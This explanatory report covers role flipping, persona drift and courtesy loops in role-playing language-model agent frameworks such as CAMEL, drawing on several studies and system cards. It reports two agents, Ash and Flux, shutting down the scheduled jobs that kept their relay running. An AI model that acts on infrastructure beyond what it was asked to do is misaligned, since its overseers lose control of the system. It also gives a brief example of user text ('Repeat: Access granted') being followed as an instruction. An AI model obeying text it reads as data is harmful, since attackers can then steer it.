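# Role Flipping and Persona Drift in Role-Playing Language-Model Agents

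## What is a role-playing agent framework, and what holds a role in place?

A role-playing agent framework is software that runs several copies of a language model, which exchange messages until they finish a task. The designer gives each copy a role, such as customer, programmer, planner or verifier, that defines its identity and its share of the work. Each copy is an agent, meaning that it runs in a loop with instructions, a message history and sometimes tools, such as web search or code execution.

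Agents do not always keep to their roles. Two agents may swap functions mid-conversation, typically when the one playing the assistant begins to instruct the one playing the user. This is called role flipping. An agent may also lose the character or expertise its instructions gave it over many turns, which is called persona drift. Some pairs of agents thank each other indefinitely, and some specialist agents take over another agent's job. In all of these cases, the model departs from its role even though the role description is in its context, so it helps to know what else the context contains.

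### What a model receives

A language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's software library for running models, stresses that this is also true of models built for chat. The software stores a conversation as a list of labeled messages, then flattens the list into one long sequence with special markers between the messages. The common labels are "system" for directives about how the model should behave, "user" for what the user wrote, and "assistant" for what the model wrote earlier. The resulting sequence is the context, which is everything the model can read when it writes its next message.

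The text under the "system" label is the system prompt. It usually comes first, and Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* describes such messages as "persistent instructions" that guide every later interaction. In one Hugging Face example, the system prompt specifies a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the model answers in pirate dialect. Agents need longer prompts. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for what agents read, puts the persona, instructions, tool descriptions and limits on behavior under "system". Outside input and observations go under "user", and the model's own past answers, reasoning and chosen actions go under "assistant".

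Models learn to follow these labels through training. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue all kinds of text, and train it further on conversations in this format. Before each reply, the software normally adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from it. Without that marker, many models may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Two chat models derived from the same base model can use different markers, and either performs drastically worse with the wrong set.

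Beyond this training, little separates one part of the context from another. An older edition of the guide, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, notes that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". A model learns to use the role labels as hints, and it can misread them. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) gives the example of a system prompt that tells a model to extract the verbs from a text. If the user's text is "Repeat: Access granted," the model may follow "repeat" as an instruction instead of listing it as a verb.

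### The same conversation from both sides

The chat format has room for one user and one assistant, so a designer who wants two models to talk usually presents each model to the other as the user. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of how well agents cooperate, calls this the most straightforward way to relay messages. Common software does the same. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chatbots, labels a bot's own messages "assistant" and everyone else's "user". In Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, the source code for the OpenAI agent labels a text message from any sender with a name like "planner" or "critic" as "user".

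*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), an early role-playing agent framework, includes an example in which a stock trader and a Python programmer build a trading program together. The trader's job is to give instructions, and the programmer's is to carry them out. The trader asks for the necessary code libraries, the programmer supplies the commands that install them, and the trader then asks for code that imports them. Each agent has its own copy of these three messages, and the labels in one copy are the reverse of those in the other.

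| Text | Label in the trader's context | Label in the programmer's context |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the trader's role | system | (absent) |
| Description of the programmer's role | (absent) | system |
| Trader's request to install the libraries | assistant | user |
| Programmer's installation commands | user | assistant |
| Trader's request to import the libraries | assistant | user |

The programmer's copy of the conversation looks like an ordinary chat, in which a user asks for something and an assistant provides it. In the trader's copy, the agent that is supposed to act as the user writes all its messages in the assistant's place and receives the programmer's answers as if a human user had typed them. The instruction to lead appears only in the system prompt, and the chat format around it is the one in which the model learned to help whoever sends the user messages.

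A smaller problem is that the trader has to speak first, and some model providers do not accept a history that begins with an assistant message. Designers therefore insert a filler message from a user who does not exist. *The Collaboration Gap* describes a few ways to show the model who wrote what, such as putting a prefix like "[other agent]:" before each relayed message or pasting the whole dialogue into a single user message as a transcript. With either method, the model still writes its reply as the assistant.

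Some evidence suggests that models trained as assistants have trouble playing the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, had models play a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant in the conversation then said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who wanted to know would have no answer to give, but the four assistant models playing the user gave one in roughly 20 to 60 percent of conversations. GPT-4o did so most often and the smaller GPT-4o-mini least. Models trained on the human side of real conversations stayed in the user's role more than 90 percent of the time, which suggests that the problem comes from assistant training rather than the difficulty of the role. The test looks at a single reply, and the assistant models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

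Poor acting of this kind has effects beyond the conversation because developers also use simulated users to train assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants trained with role-playing models performed much worse when they were paired with a simulator that had learned from real users.

### Why designers assign roles

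Designers accept these complications because dividing the work has advantages. An agent with a narrow job can have detailed instructions for that job and a context free of the other agents' material. A planner's prompt might explain how to break up a software project, while a programmer's prompt covers coding conventions and leaves out schedules. AutoGen and similar frameworks also let the designer choose a model for each agent, so an expensive model can plan while cheaper ones do routine work.

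Roles also let one agent check another. A verifier that starts with a fresh context has not read the reasoning that led the programmer into a mistake, so it has a better chance of catching the mistake. Because the agents communicate in written messages, an engineer can review a failed project and find the step where it went wrong.

These benefits disappear if the agents leave their roles. If a verifier begins to rewrite the code, no agent is left to check the result. If a cheap model takes over the planning, the money spent on a better planner is wasted, and the written record lists the wrong agent as the plan's author.

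### Persona and function

The word "role" covers both an agent's persona and its function. The persona is who the agent is, including its character, its expertise and the person or company it represents. The function is what the agent may do, such as run code, look up prices or hand a task to another agent. The persona is almost always text in the context, while software outside the model can enforce at least part of the function.

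The frameworks' settings separate an agent's persona from its powers. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.agents*, the reference page for AutoGen's ready-made agents, lists settings for an agent's name, model, tools, permitted handoffs, description and system prompt. AG2, a related framework, also takes the system prompt as text, by default "You are a helpful AI Assistant.", and has separate settings for functions and code execution. A designer who changes only the system prompt, from "You are a programmer" to "You are a verifier", gives the agent a new persona but leaves its powers unchanged. The text can also affect who speaks next, because a manager agent in AG2 can decide when to call on a colleague by reading that colleague's description, which is a copy of the system prompt unless the designer writes one.

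*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that negotiate with each other, formally describes an agent as (*I*, *O*, *T*, *U*, *π*), where *I* is its identity, *O* its objective, *T* its tools, *U* a statement of what counts as a good outcome for it, and *π* the language model. *I*, *O* and *U* all go into the system prompt as text. *T* belongs to the surrounding program, which keeps each agent's tools and their results private and passes only the written messages across. In the study's hotel scenario, the hotel's agent can look up rooms and prices, but the customer's agent cannot, even if it slips into talking like a hotel.

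It can, however, start to argue for the hotel's interests, and no permission setting will prevent that. Much of a role concerns what the agent writes, such as whether it gives instructions or follows them, whose side it bargains for, and whether it criticizes a piece of work or accepts it. To control this, designers rely mainly on the wording of the prompt. CAMEL-AI's *Societies*, the current documentation of the trader-and-programmer framework, includes the ban on flipping roles in a list of "Built-in Prompt Rules". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, point out that anyone who uses a system prompt implicitly assumes that the model will keep following it throughout the conversation.

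### Decomposition hierarchies

The idea of giving copies of one system separate parts of a problem predates chat agents. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed a version of it for tasks so hard that a human can neither demonstrate them nor judge the result. *Capability amplification* (2019), an essay he first published in 2016, gives the example of a person who wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and a question-answering system, *A*, that cannot say. The person asks *A* how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. With several calls to *A*, the person has answered a question that a single call could not. In the fuller version, a leading agent puts questions to subagents, which can create subagents of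 their own. This forms a decomposition hierarchy, a tree of model calls in which each call splits its question, passes the parts down and combines the answers.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a training method called iterated amplification. It starts with a human expert *H* and an untrained agent *X*. *H* breaks a question into subquestions, copies of *X* answer them, and *H* combines the results. *X* then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved *X*. At first *X* answers at random, so *H* has to work without its help. Once *X* has learned to answer simple questions, *H* can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, which *X* learns in turn. A second model learns to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines answers, so that the human has less to do. On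 five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, *X* learned almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. A hand-written algorithm took the human's place in these experiments, so they show that the training process can work but not that people can break real problems into suitable pieces.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH," is Christiano's idealized version of the tree. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. If *H*(*Q*, *M*) is the person's answer to question *Q* with the help of machine *M*, then HCH(*Q*) = *H*(*Q*, HCH). No computer could run the whole tree. Christiano proposed it as a precise way to say what a person's judgment would be with unlimited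 help, and *Capability amplification* argues that repeated amplification would, under some simple assumptions, converge on something very similar.

All of these schemes depend on each participant doing its own part, because no participant needs to understand the whole. Christiano imagines copies of a person who has never seen calculus and works for only one day. Together they must write a very good textbook on general relativity. No single copy may be able to learn the theory in a day, so the understanding has to be spread over many copies, though each sentence must still be correct. If a copy asked to check one equation tries to rewrite the chapter, or returns the question unanswered, the copy above may be unable to tell, because it delegated the question for lack of time or knowledge. The mistake then moves up the tree. In iterated amplification, it also enters the data from which the next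 *X* learns.

Christiano's ideal puts a human at every point in the tree, and a human would normally remember the question. A language model in the same position can rely only on its context. That context may be just one question and one answer, much shorter than a chat between a trader and a programmer, so it is not obvious that a hierarchy would suffer from the same failures.

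## How did roles break down in the first two-agent framework?

The evidence on these failures starts with long chats in the 2023 study of CAMEL, which introduced the trader and the programmer. Li and colleagues built CAMEL to test whether a second model could replace the human who normally steers a chatbot through a complex task. Someone who knows nothing about trading would struggle to write good prompts for a trading program, and even an expert has to read each answer and decide what to ask for next. With CAMEL, the human supplies only an idea and two job titles.

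The study was also meant to produce training data, since two agents can write instructions and responses far faster than people can. This helps explain why CAMEL imposed a rigid message format on its agents and why the software abandoned conversations that went wrong instead of trying to save them.

### From one idea to 25,000 conversations

Both agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model that is now several generations old. Before they started, a separate model call, the task specifier, turned the human's idea into a concrete task. For example, it expanded the idea of a stock-trading bot into a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades according to whether they are positive or negative. Li and colleagues added this step because agents usually need a concrete task, which a human from outside the field may find hard to write.

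The agents then took turns. The user (the agent in charge, such as the trader) sent an "Instruction:" and an "Input:", which held any material the instruction required, such as a ticker symbol, or just "None". The assistant replied with a "Solution:" and closed with "Next request." If *M*ₜ is the conversation up to round *t*, the user *U* writes the next instruction after reading that conversation, and the assistant *A* reads both the conversation and the new instruction before it answers:

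*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ)

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

The software adds the new pair to the conversation, and the next round begins. Whether *I* is an instruction and *S* a solution depends on what the two models write, because the equations don't enforce either.

To study many conversations at once, Li and colleagues automated the human's part as well. The model generated 50 occupations for the assistant, 50 for the user, and ten tasks for each pairing. The resulting dataset, AI Society, has 25,000 conversations. Some pairings are natural and others are strained, such as an actor helping an accountant prepare financial statements. A second dataset, Code, pairs a programmer in one of 20 languages with a person from one of 50 fields.

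### Four failures

Role flipping, in which the assistant starts giving instructions and the user starts helping, was one of four recurring problems Li and colleagues found in the conversations. In a chat about reviewing translated documents, the user asked for access to a Google Docs folder and, in the same message, promised to share that folder. The assistant replied in the user's format, with an "Instruction:" to send the first document and an "Input:" naming it. The user apologized that "as an AI language model" it could not see the documents, and offered advice on grammar and punctuation if the assistant would name the next one. The assistant then issued another instruction. The confusion seems to have started before the flip, when the user's request left it unclear who had the folder.

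Some assistants repeated an instruction without taking over the user's role. When one user asked for an exercise to help actors take direction, the assistant began "Sure, here's an exercise" and then copied out the instruction and its input, which gave the user nothing to build on.

Other assistants gave flake replies, which promise work but contain none. One user asked for a script that would generate all possible input combinations for an application, and the assistant replied only that it would write the script. A human programmer could reasonably say this and do the work later, but these agents did all their work inside their messages, so the reply produced no script.

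The last problem was conversations that never ended. In one chat, the assistant asked whether the user needed anything else. The user declined, thanked it, and offered to help if the assistant had "any further questions". The two then said goodbye repeatedly. At one point the assistant remarked that they seemed to be stuck in a loop, but it asked again if it could help with anything, and the goodbyes resumed. Each agent could only respond by sending another message, so noticing the loop did not end it.

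### The inception prompt

Li and colleagues tried to prevent these failures with the wording of the system prompts. They called their method inception prompting because humans write prompts only at the start, and the agents prompt each other after that. They wrote each agent's system prompt in its partner's voice, so in the programmer's prompt "you" is the programmer and "I" is the trader. The trader's prompt reverses the pronouns. The two prompts are otherwise as similar as possible, so each agent reads its partner's duties as well as its own.

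| Clause | Agent | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder never to forget which role is "you" and which is "I" | Both | Fix each agent's identity |
| "Never flip roles!" | Both | Prevent role flipping |
| "Never instruct me!" | Assistant | Prevent role flipping |
| "You should instruct me not ask me questions." | User | Prevent role flipping |
| A reminder of the task, with "Never forget our task!" | Both | Keep the conversation on topic |
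| Give one instruction at a time | User | Keep each exchange simple |
| Begin with "Solution:" and be specific, with examples | Assistant | Prevent flake replies and keep to the format |
| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Return the turn to the user and keep the work moving |
| Decline impossible, immoral or illegal instructions and explain why | Assistant | Prevent harmful or false answers |
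| Write only an "Instruction:" and an "Input:" | User | Keep the user in charge and produce usable training data |
| Send a fixed code word when the task is complete | User | Prevent endless messages |
| Never send the code word before the task is solved | User | Prevent an early ending |

Several clauses guard against role flipping, but none forbids the assistant to repeat an instruction. The closest is a general requirement for a "specific solution" that completes what the user asked for.

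Another gap in the AI Society prompt is that it lets the assistant ask questions. Li and colleagues found that these can contribute to role flipping, presumably because a question puts the user in the position of answering. The prompt for the Code dataset closes this gap with the instruction "you only answer questions". It also bans flake solutions by name and requires declarative sentences in the simple present tense, which would rule out any sentence that starts with "I will".

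### How the conversations ended

Because the prompts could not guarantee good behavior, the software also applied termination conditions, which are rules that end a conversation from outside. A chat stopped when any of these happened:

- The user gave no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant gave the user an instruction.
- The user sent the code word for a completed task.
- Either agent reached gpt-3.5-turbo's token limit.
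- The conversation reached 40 messages.

The rules are stricter with the assistant than with the user. A single instruction from the assistant ends the chat, because Li and colleagues take it as a sign of role reversal, but a user that stops instructing has three rounds to recover. The 40-message limit is mainly meant to control costs. The model rereads the whole conversation before each new message, so the total cost grows with the square of the conversation's length. Li and colleagues warn that without such a limit, agents that keep thanking each other could use thousands of model calls and hundreds of dollars.

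The study's closest measure of a failure rate is how often each rule ended a chat. In AI Society, more chats ended because the assistant gave an instruction than for any other reason. The rules allow at most six kinds of ending, counting each agent's token limit separately, so this kind must account for at least a sixth of the dataset, or more than 4,000 chats. This happened even though every assistant's system prompt included "Never instruct me!" Some of these assistants may have been repeating instructions rather than truly flipping roles, since the assistant that copied out the acting exercise also wrote an "Instruction:" line.

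In the Code dataset, most chats ended at the token limit, because programs take up a lot of text. Few chats in either dataset reached 40 messages. Endless conversations could still have been common, because two agents that only say goodbye would normally break the three-round rule long before reaching 40 messages.

Li and colleagues also tested two changes to the AI Society setup. In one, they removed the requirement that the assistant begin with "Solution:" and end with "Next request." In the other, they kept the original prompt and added a task planner, a model call that split the task into subtasks, which both agents saw before they started. With either change, many more conversations ended with the code word and fewer ended because the assistant gave an instruction, but flake replies became much more common.

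Surprisingly, assistants gave fewer instructions without the format that was meant to keep them in their role. One possible reason is that "Next request." is itself a demand on the user. Another is that an instruction always follows "Next request.", so a model that continues the pattern too far will write the next instruction itself. The effect on flake replies fits the format's purpose better, but Li and colleagues counted flake messages per dataset, and conversations that don't end early have more messages that could be flakes.

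These tests provide little evidence about individual clauses. The first removed two formatting rules together, and neither test removed the ban on flipping roles, so it is unknown whether "Never flip roles!" reduced flips at all. The tests do suggest that a clause written to prevent one failure can make another more likely.

### Answer quality

The strongest evidence for CAMEL is the quality of its answers. Li and colleagues picked 100 AI Society tasks at random and had GPT-4, a stronger model, condense each conversation into one solution. Human judges compared it with an answer gpt-3.5-turbo wrote in a single attempt. Of their 453 votes, 76.3 percent favored CAMEL's solution, 10.4 percent favored the single attempt, and the rest were draws. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred CAMEL's solution on 73 percent of these tasks and on 76 percent of 100 tasks from the Code dataset.

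None of these figures measures role stability. GPT-4's summary leaves out who wrote which message, so a conversation in which the agents swapped roles halfway through could still produce the winning answer. In the comparison, a stronger model also edits only one side's answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may prefer longer answers even when they are not the best.

In one of CAMEL's own examples, the task was to create a tool that analyzes film footage and suggests the best cuts. CAMEL's solution has working detail, including scripts that split a video into frames and track faces, but none of the scripts suggests a cut. It ends with a note that the reader could develop them further to do so. The single attempt is a vague six-step plan, but it covers the whole task. A judge could reasonably prefer the scripts, but readers couldn't tell from that vote whether the filmmaker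 had stayed in charge of the programmer.

### A later count of role flips

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, a study of flaws in text that models generate as data, counted role flips in AI Society using the labels that the agents had to include in their messages. A message counted as a flip if the user wrote "Solution:" or the assistant wrote "Instruction:", unless it contained both labels. A message with neither label counted as an interruption. Interruptions were often apologies or empty praise.

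By this measure, 2.94 percent of conversations, or about 735 of the 25,000, contained a flip. That is fewer than the thousands of chats that ended because the assistant gave an instruction, probably because every flip that Das and colleagues found was on the user's side. The software stopped a chat at the assistant's first instruction, and that message apparently never entered the published conversation. A user that began to write solutions had three rounds before the software intervened, so its flips stayed in the data. The 2.94 percent therefore covers only the user's flips, and the rate for both agents would be much higher.

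The label test takes little enough compute to run on every message, but it misses a user agent that does the assistant's work without writing "Solution:". It would also count an assistant that merely copies an instruction as having flipped roles.

Das and colleagues reproduce two conversations in which the roles flip in different ways. In the first, the accountant asks the actor to retrieve bank statements, then to retrieve credit card statements, and then to enter the expenses into accounting software. Each time the actor answers "Solution: I will...", a flake reply in the correct format. The accountant then apologizes for an unspecified error and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction. When the actor repeats it, the accountant replies with its own "Solution:", promising to enter the expenses itself, and the actor writes, "Next request, please."

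The request to repeat the instruction seems to have caused this flip. It led the actor to send an instruction, which appeared in the accountant's context under the "user" label, where a chat model's instructions normally appear. The accountant responded as an assistant would.

In the second conversation, a social media manager works with a zoologist on a question-and-answer session about animals. The zoologist recommends three guest speakers, and the manager repeats the recommendation word for word, including the phrase "Based on my expertise". The zoologist moves on to the next part of the task without waiting for an instruction. Two messages later, the manager is giving instructions again. The test counts both conversations as flipped, although the manager in the second copied only one message.

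Interruptions like the accountant's apology appeared in 26.12 percent of conversations, and 8.22 percent of those conversations also contained a flip. These figures imply that only about 1.1 percent of conversations without an interruption contained a flip. In 88.8 percent of conversations with both, the first interruption came before the flip. Das and colleagues suggest that the assistant's replies confuse the user, which then loses its role.

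The order of events fits that account but does not prove it. Longer conversations have more room for both interruptions and flips, even if neither causes the other. If flips tend to come late for some other reason, most other events will come before them anyway. In the accounting example, the user was also the first to interrupt, so the assistant was not solely responsible. A direct test would insert an apology into half of a set of otherwise identical conversations and compare how many flip in each half.

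Das and colleagues found that flip rates also varied by the user's occupation, with up to a tenfold difference between occupations such as web developer and accountant. Differences in conversation length did not explain this. Each occupation has 500 conversations, so at the average rate about 15 of them would contain a flip. If all 50 occupations had the same underlying risk, chance alone would spread the counts from roughly 7 to 24. A tenfold difference is much larger than that, so some occupations are probably harder for the model to maintain, though chance may exaggerate the extremes. The cause is unclear, since the occupation also determined which tasks the model proposed. A task that needs real bank statements may lead to more empty promises and confusion than one that needs only ideas.

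### Does the risk grow during a conversation?

Conversations with a role flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset. Das and colleagues think this shows that the model becomes less able to keep its role as a conversation goes on. But the same pattern would appear if the risk of a flip were the same for every message, because a longer conversation has more messages in which a flip can happen.

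Suppose that every message has a 1 percent chance of being a flip, and that a dataset contains equal numbers of 10-message and 20-message chats. The average chat has 15 messages. The chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0956 for a short chat and 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.1821 for a long one. Most flipped chats are therefore long ones, and their average length is

(10 × 0.0956 + 20 × 0.1821) / (0.0956 + 0.1821) ≈ 16.6 messages.

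Flipped chats are longer than average here even though the twentieth message is no riskier than the first.

The gap in the real data is wider, at 5.7 messages instead of 1.6, but a constant risk could also produce it. When the risk per message is small, the average length of flipped chats is approximately *μ* + *σ*²/*μ*, where *μ* is the average length of all chats and *σ* is the standard deviation of their lengths. With *μ* = 14.4 and *σ* of about 9, the formula gives 20.1, a gap of 5.7. A *σ* of 9 is plausible for chats that can stop after a few messages or continue to 40.

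The termination rules may have widened the gap further. They ended conversations when the assistant flipped, which lowered the dataset's average conversation length. But a flip by the user could make a conversation longer, because an agent writing solutions will not announce that the task is complete.

The timing of the flips is better evidence. Das and colleagues found that they rarely happened in the first six messages of a chat. If nearly every chat lasts that long, those messages make up about 42 percent of the dataset (6 of an average 14.4 per chat). If the risk were constant, about the same share of flips would happen there. Far fewer did, so the risk must have been lower at the start than later.

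The risk of a flip may still not keep rising after the sixth message. It could climb steadily, or it could jump once the opening is over and then stay level. Telling which would require dividing, for each message position, the number of chats that first flipped there by the number that had reached it without a flip.

The agents might also keep their roles at the start for reasons that have little to do with fading instructions. In CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.societies.role_playing*, a 2025 version of the library, the default first message contains a request for the user agent to begin giving instructions and the line "Only reply with Instruction and Input." If the original experiments opened in a similar way, the user agent had a reminder of its job right before its first message. The first steps of a task are also often obvious, such as installing the necessary libraries, and leave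 little room for confusion.

### Role flips in the current library

CAMEL is still in use. An earlier guide, CAMEL-AI's *Society*, says the framework's agents "overcome" role flipping, repeated instructions, flake replies and endless messages. CAMEL-AI's current guide describes "zero-role-flip agent collaboration" and says that user and assistant "never switch". The protection it describes consists largely of the prompt rules from 2023. Under those rules, more chats in the original study ended with an instruction from the assistant than in any other way.

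The software does little to enforce the promise. In the 2025 source code, the function that runs each round passes the assistant's last message to the user and the user's reply to the assistant. It does not check whether the assistant has given an instruction or the user has written a solution. The "strict turn-taking" in the guide can guarantee only that the two agents alternate, which they also do when their roles flip.

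The guide's sample program stops if either agent reports that it has terminated, if the user sends the code word, or after 50 rounds. Each round contains one message from each agent, so a chat can reach 100 messages, compared with 40 in the original study. The sample omits the rule that ended a chat as soon as the assistant gave an instruction. The guide also advises designers to watch for infinite loops.

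Designers can add some protection themselves. CAMEL-AI's current reference page, *Camel.societies.role playing*, lists optional settings for a task planner, a stop signal that another program can send, and a critic, which is an agent or human who can choose between several proposed messages. None of these settings is specifically for detecting flips, although the label test that Das and colleagues used would take only a few lines of code. The default model is now GPT-4o mini instead of gpt-3.5-turbo. A newer model might flip less often, but that would not help the library detect flips.

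A role flip is harder to notice when the pair is part of a larger system. CAMEL-AI's *camel.societies.workforce.role playing worker* describes a component that contains a role-playing conversation and acts as one worker on a team. In a 2024 version, shown in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.workforce.role_playing_worker*, the worker joins the finished conversation into one transcript and prepares a prompt to summarize it. If the other workers see only the summary, they may not be able to tell that the trader ended up taking orders from the programmer.

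## Why do agents get stuck thanking each other, and what ends it?

A courtesy loop is an exchange of thanks or goodbyes that continues without advancing the task. In one example, two CAMEL agents kept saying goodbye to each other. Each message is a reasonable reply to the one before it, and the loop comes largely from how the software connects the agents.

Suppose the programmer delivers the last piece of a trading program and the trader writes, "Thank you, that's everything." The software passes this message to the programmer's model, which has to reply. It says the trader is welcome and offers more help. The software passes that back to the trader's model, which also has to reply. It politely declines the offer, which gives the programmer another message to answer.

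After a few rounds, the context is full of goodbyes, and a model tends to continue a pattern that has repeated several times. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with their own email and chat accounts, that models can enter "self-reinforcing loops that are difficult to escape", although newer models have overcome many of the older forms. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes an extreme case in which two models started from a given sentence and talked for 25 turns. Most conversations stayed coherent for several steps, but then each model began repeating the other's last message, often until the turns ran out.

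An agent can't end the exchange by saying less, because the software delivers short messages just as it delivers long ones. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behavior and safety, describes some conversations that two copies of the model ended by exchanging descriptions of silence or blank messages, each of which still required a reply.

Noticing the loop doesn't help much either. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes a conversation in which one copy sends a handshake emoji and promises not to reply to any further symbol. The other copy thanks it for this "real gift" and says its own message will be the last. The first copy then replies with a turtle. It may have had no way to keep its promise, since the software prompted it for another message.

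The best evidence that the missing exit matters comes from the Opus 4 experiments. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still thanked each other profusely, but they usually reached a natural conclusion instead of continuing into emoji and silence. The offer of an exit may itself have suggested leaving, so this is not a perfect test, but it does show that two very polite agents can stop if the software lets them.

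### Loops in models from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic gave the Opus 4 copies almost nothing to do, connecting them with prompts such as "You have complete freedom." It analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit or emoji. In one conversation, a single spiral emoji appeared 2,725 times. Anthropic called this end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to settle into.

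This was less common when Opus 4 had a specific task or role, but about 13 percent of such interactions in automated safety tests still reached the same state within 50 turns.

For the 2026 report, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The celebratory symbols and affirmations appeared in 32 percent of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. The newer models got stuck in other ways. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66 percent of conversations, and copies of Opus 4.6 did so in 57 percent. 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not conclude.

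Agents with a real job can do this too. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small office shop, the company added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and discussed business in a Slack channel. Employees sometimes woke up to find the agents had chatted all night. In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius answered with an "ultimate final response and conclusion" that repeated Cash's phrases. The duration is the agents' own figure and may not be accurate, but the exchange has the structure of a courtesy loop, since each announcement that the work was complete gave the other agent something to congratulate.

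The long exchange in *Agents of Chaos* had a different cause. In February 2026, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. Both ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model. They talked for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol, and then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going. The one-hour figure comes from the edition of the study that links to the raw logs, though some accounts say the exchange lasted nine days or more. Bau Lab's companion page, *Suggestions*, collects corrections that came from checking the study against those logs.

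This case is weak evidence about courtesy. The agents kept talking because a person had told them to answer every message with a question, and they produced new work while talking. The case is more useful as evidence that agents can end an exchange when they control the program that keeps it going.

### Courtesies, repeated steps and favorite subjects

The right way to fix a loop depends on what the agents are repeating. In a courtesy loop, the agents have finished the task or never had one, so ending the conversation loses nothing. But an agent that keeps repeating a step of an unfinished task needs to try something else rather than end the conversation.

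Shapira and colleagues set up an agent with instructions to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering emails it had already answered because its instructions didn't specify when an email was finished. The repetition didn't depend on another agent thanking or encouraging it. The researchers first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and finally restricted it to unread messages.

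*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) uses the potentially misleading name "polite loops" for negotiations in which an agent rewords a failed offer and makes it again. Each message is fluent and courteous, but the agent is repeating a strategy that has failed. Saying goodbye would end the negotiation without an agreement.

Drift into a favorite subject differs in that the agents may not repeat themselves for many turns. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, attributes it to small biases that accumulate. When a model that leans slightly toward a subject talks to a copy of itself, each reply builds on the lean in the previous message and adds a little more. For example, a tendency that grew by 10 percent with every message would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). Asterisk's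 *Claude Finds God*, an interview with two Anthropic researchers, describes the stage between philosophy and bliss as "spirals of gratitude", so drift can lead into a courtesy loop.

Results for different Claude models suggest that converging on a favorite subject and getting stuck at the end of a conversation are separate problems. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most conversations between copies of the newer models still ended in emoji or in circular talk about ending the conversation.

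In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for similar end points in models from several developers. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each message into 384 numbers that represent its content. When a model debated a copy of itself, the last messages tended to fall in a region typical of that model. The pattern remained when they stopped assigning sides and when they repeated some of the debates.

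One of their statistics is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that the two groups are separate. If *W* is a group's spread and *d* is the distance between the groups' centers, the score is

(*W*₁ + *W*₂ + *d*²) / *W*₁ = 1 + (*W*₂ + *d*²) / *W*₁

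This score is above 1 for almost any two groups, and it would be 2 for two identical groups. Four of the eight models compared score below 2, so the score alone cannot show that their end points are distinct.

The differences in style are more convincing. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each debater commented on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 when debating a copy of itself, and the next highest model scored 0.116. Similarly, in Anthropic's own experiments, half of the conversations between copies of Haiku 4.5 were mainly about the conversation itself.

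Ko and Geiping also found that these habits spread between models. Other models commented on the conversation more when they debated Haiku, and they flattered more when they debated GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini Flash Lite. If a designer pairs two different models to avoid a shared bias, one may therefore pick up the other's habits.

### Ways to end a loop

Designers can let the agents decide when to stop or give that decision to something outside the conversation. The evidence for each method comes from different models and tasks, so it doesn't support a ranking, but it shows where each is likely to fail.

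| Remedy | How the conversation ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop word held by one agent | The software finds an agreed word in that agent's message | The other agent has no way out |
| Stop tool held by both agents | Either agent calls a function that ends the chat | Either agent can quit too early |
| Message limit | The software counts to a fixed number | The count is unrelated to the state of the task |
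| Repetition detector | A program finds messages that resemble earlier ones | New wording can hide a loop |
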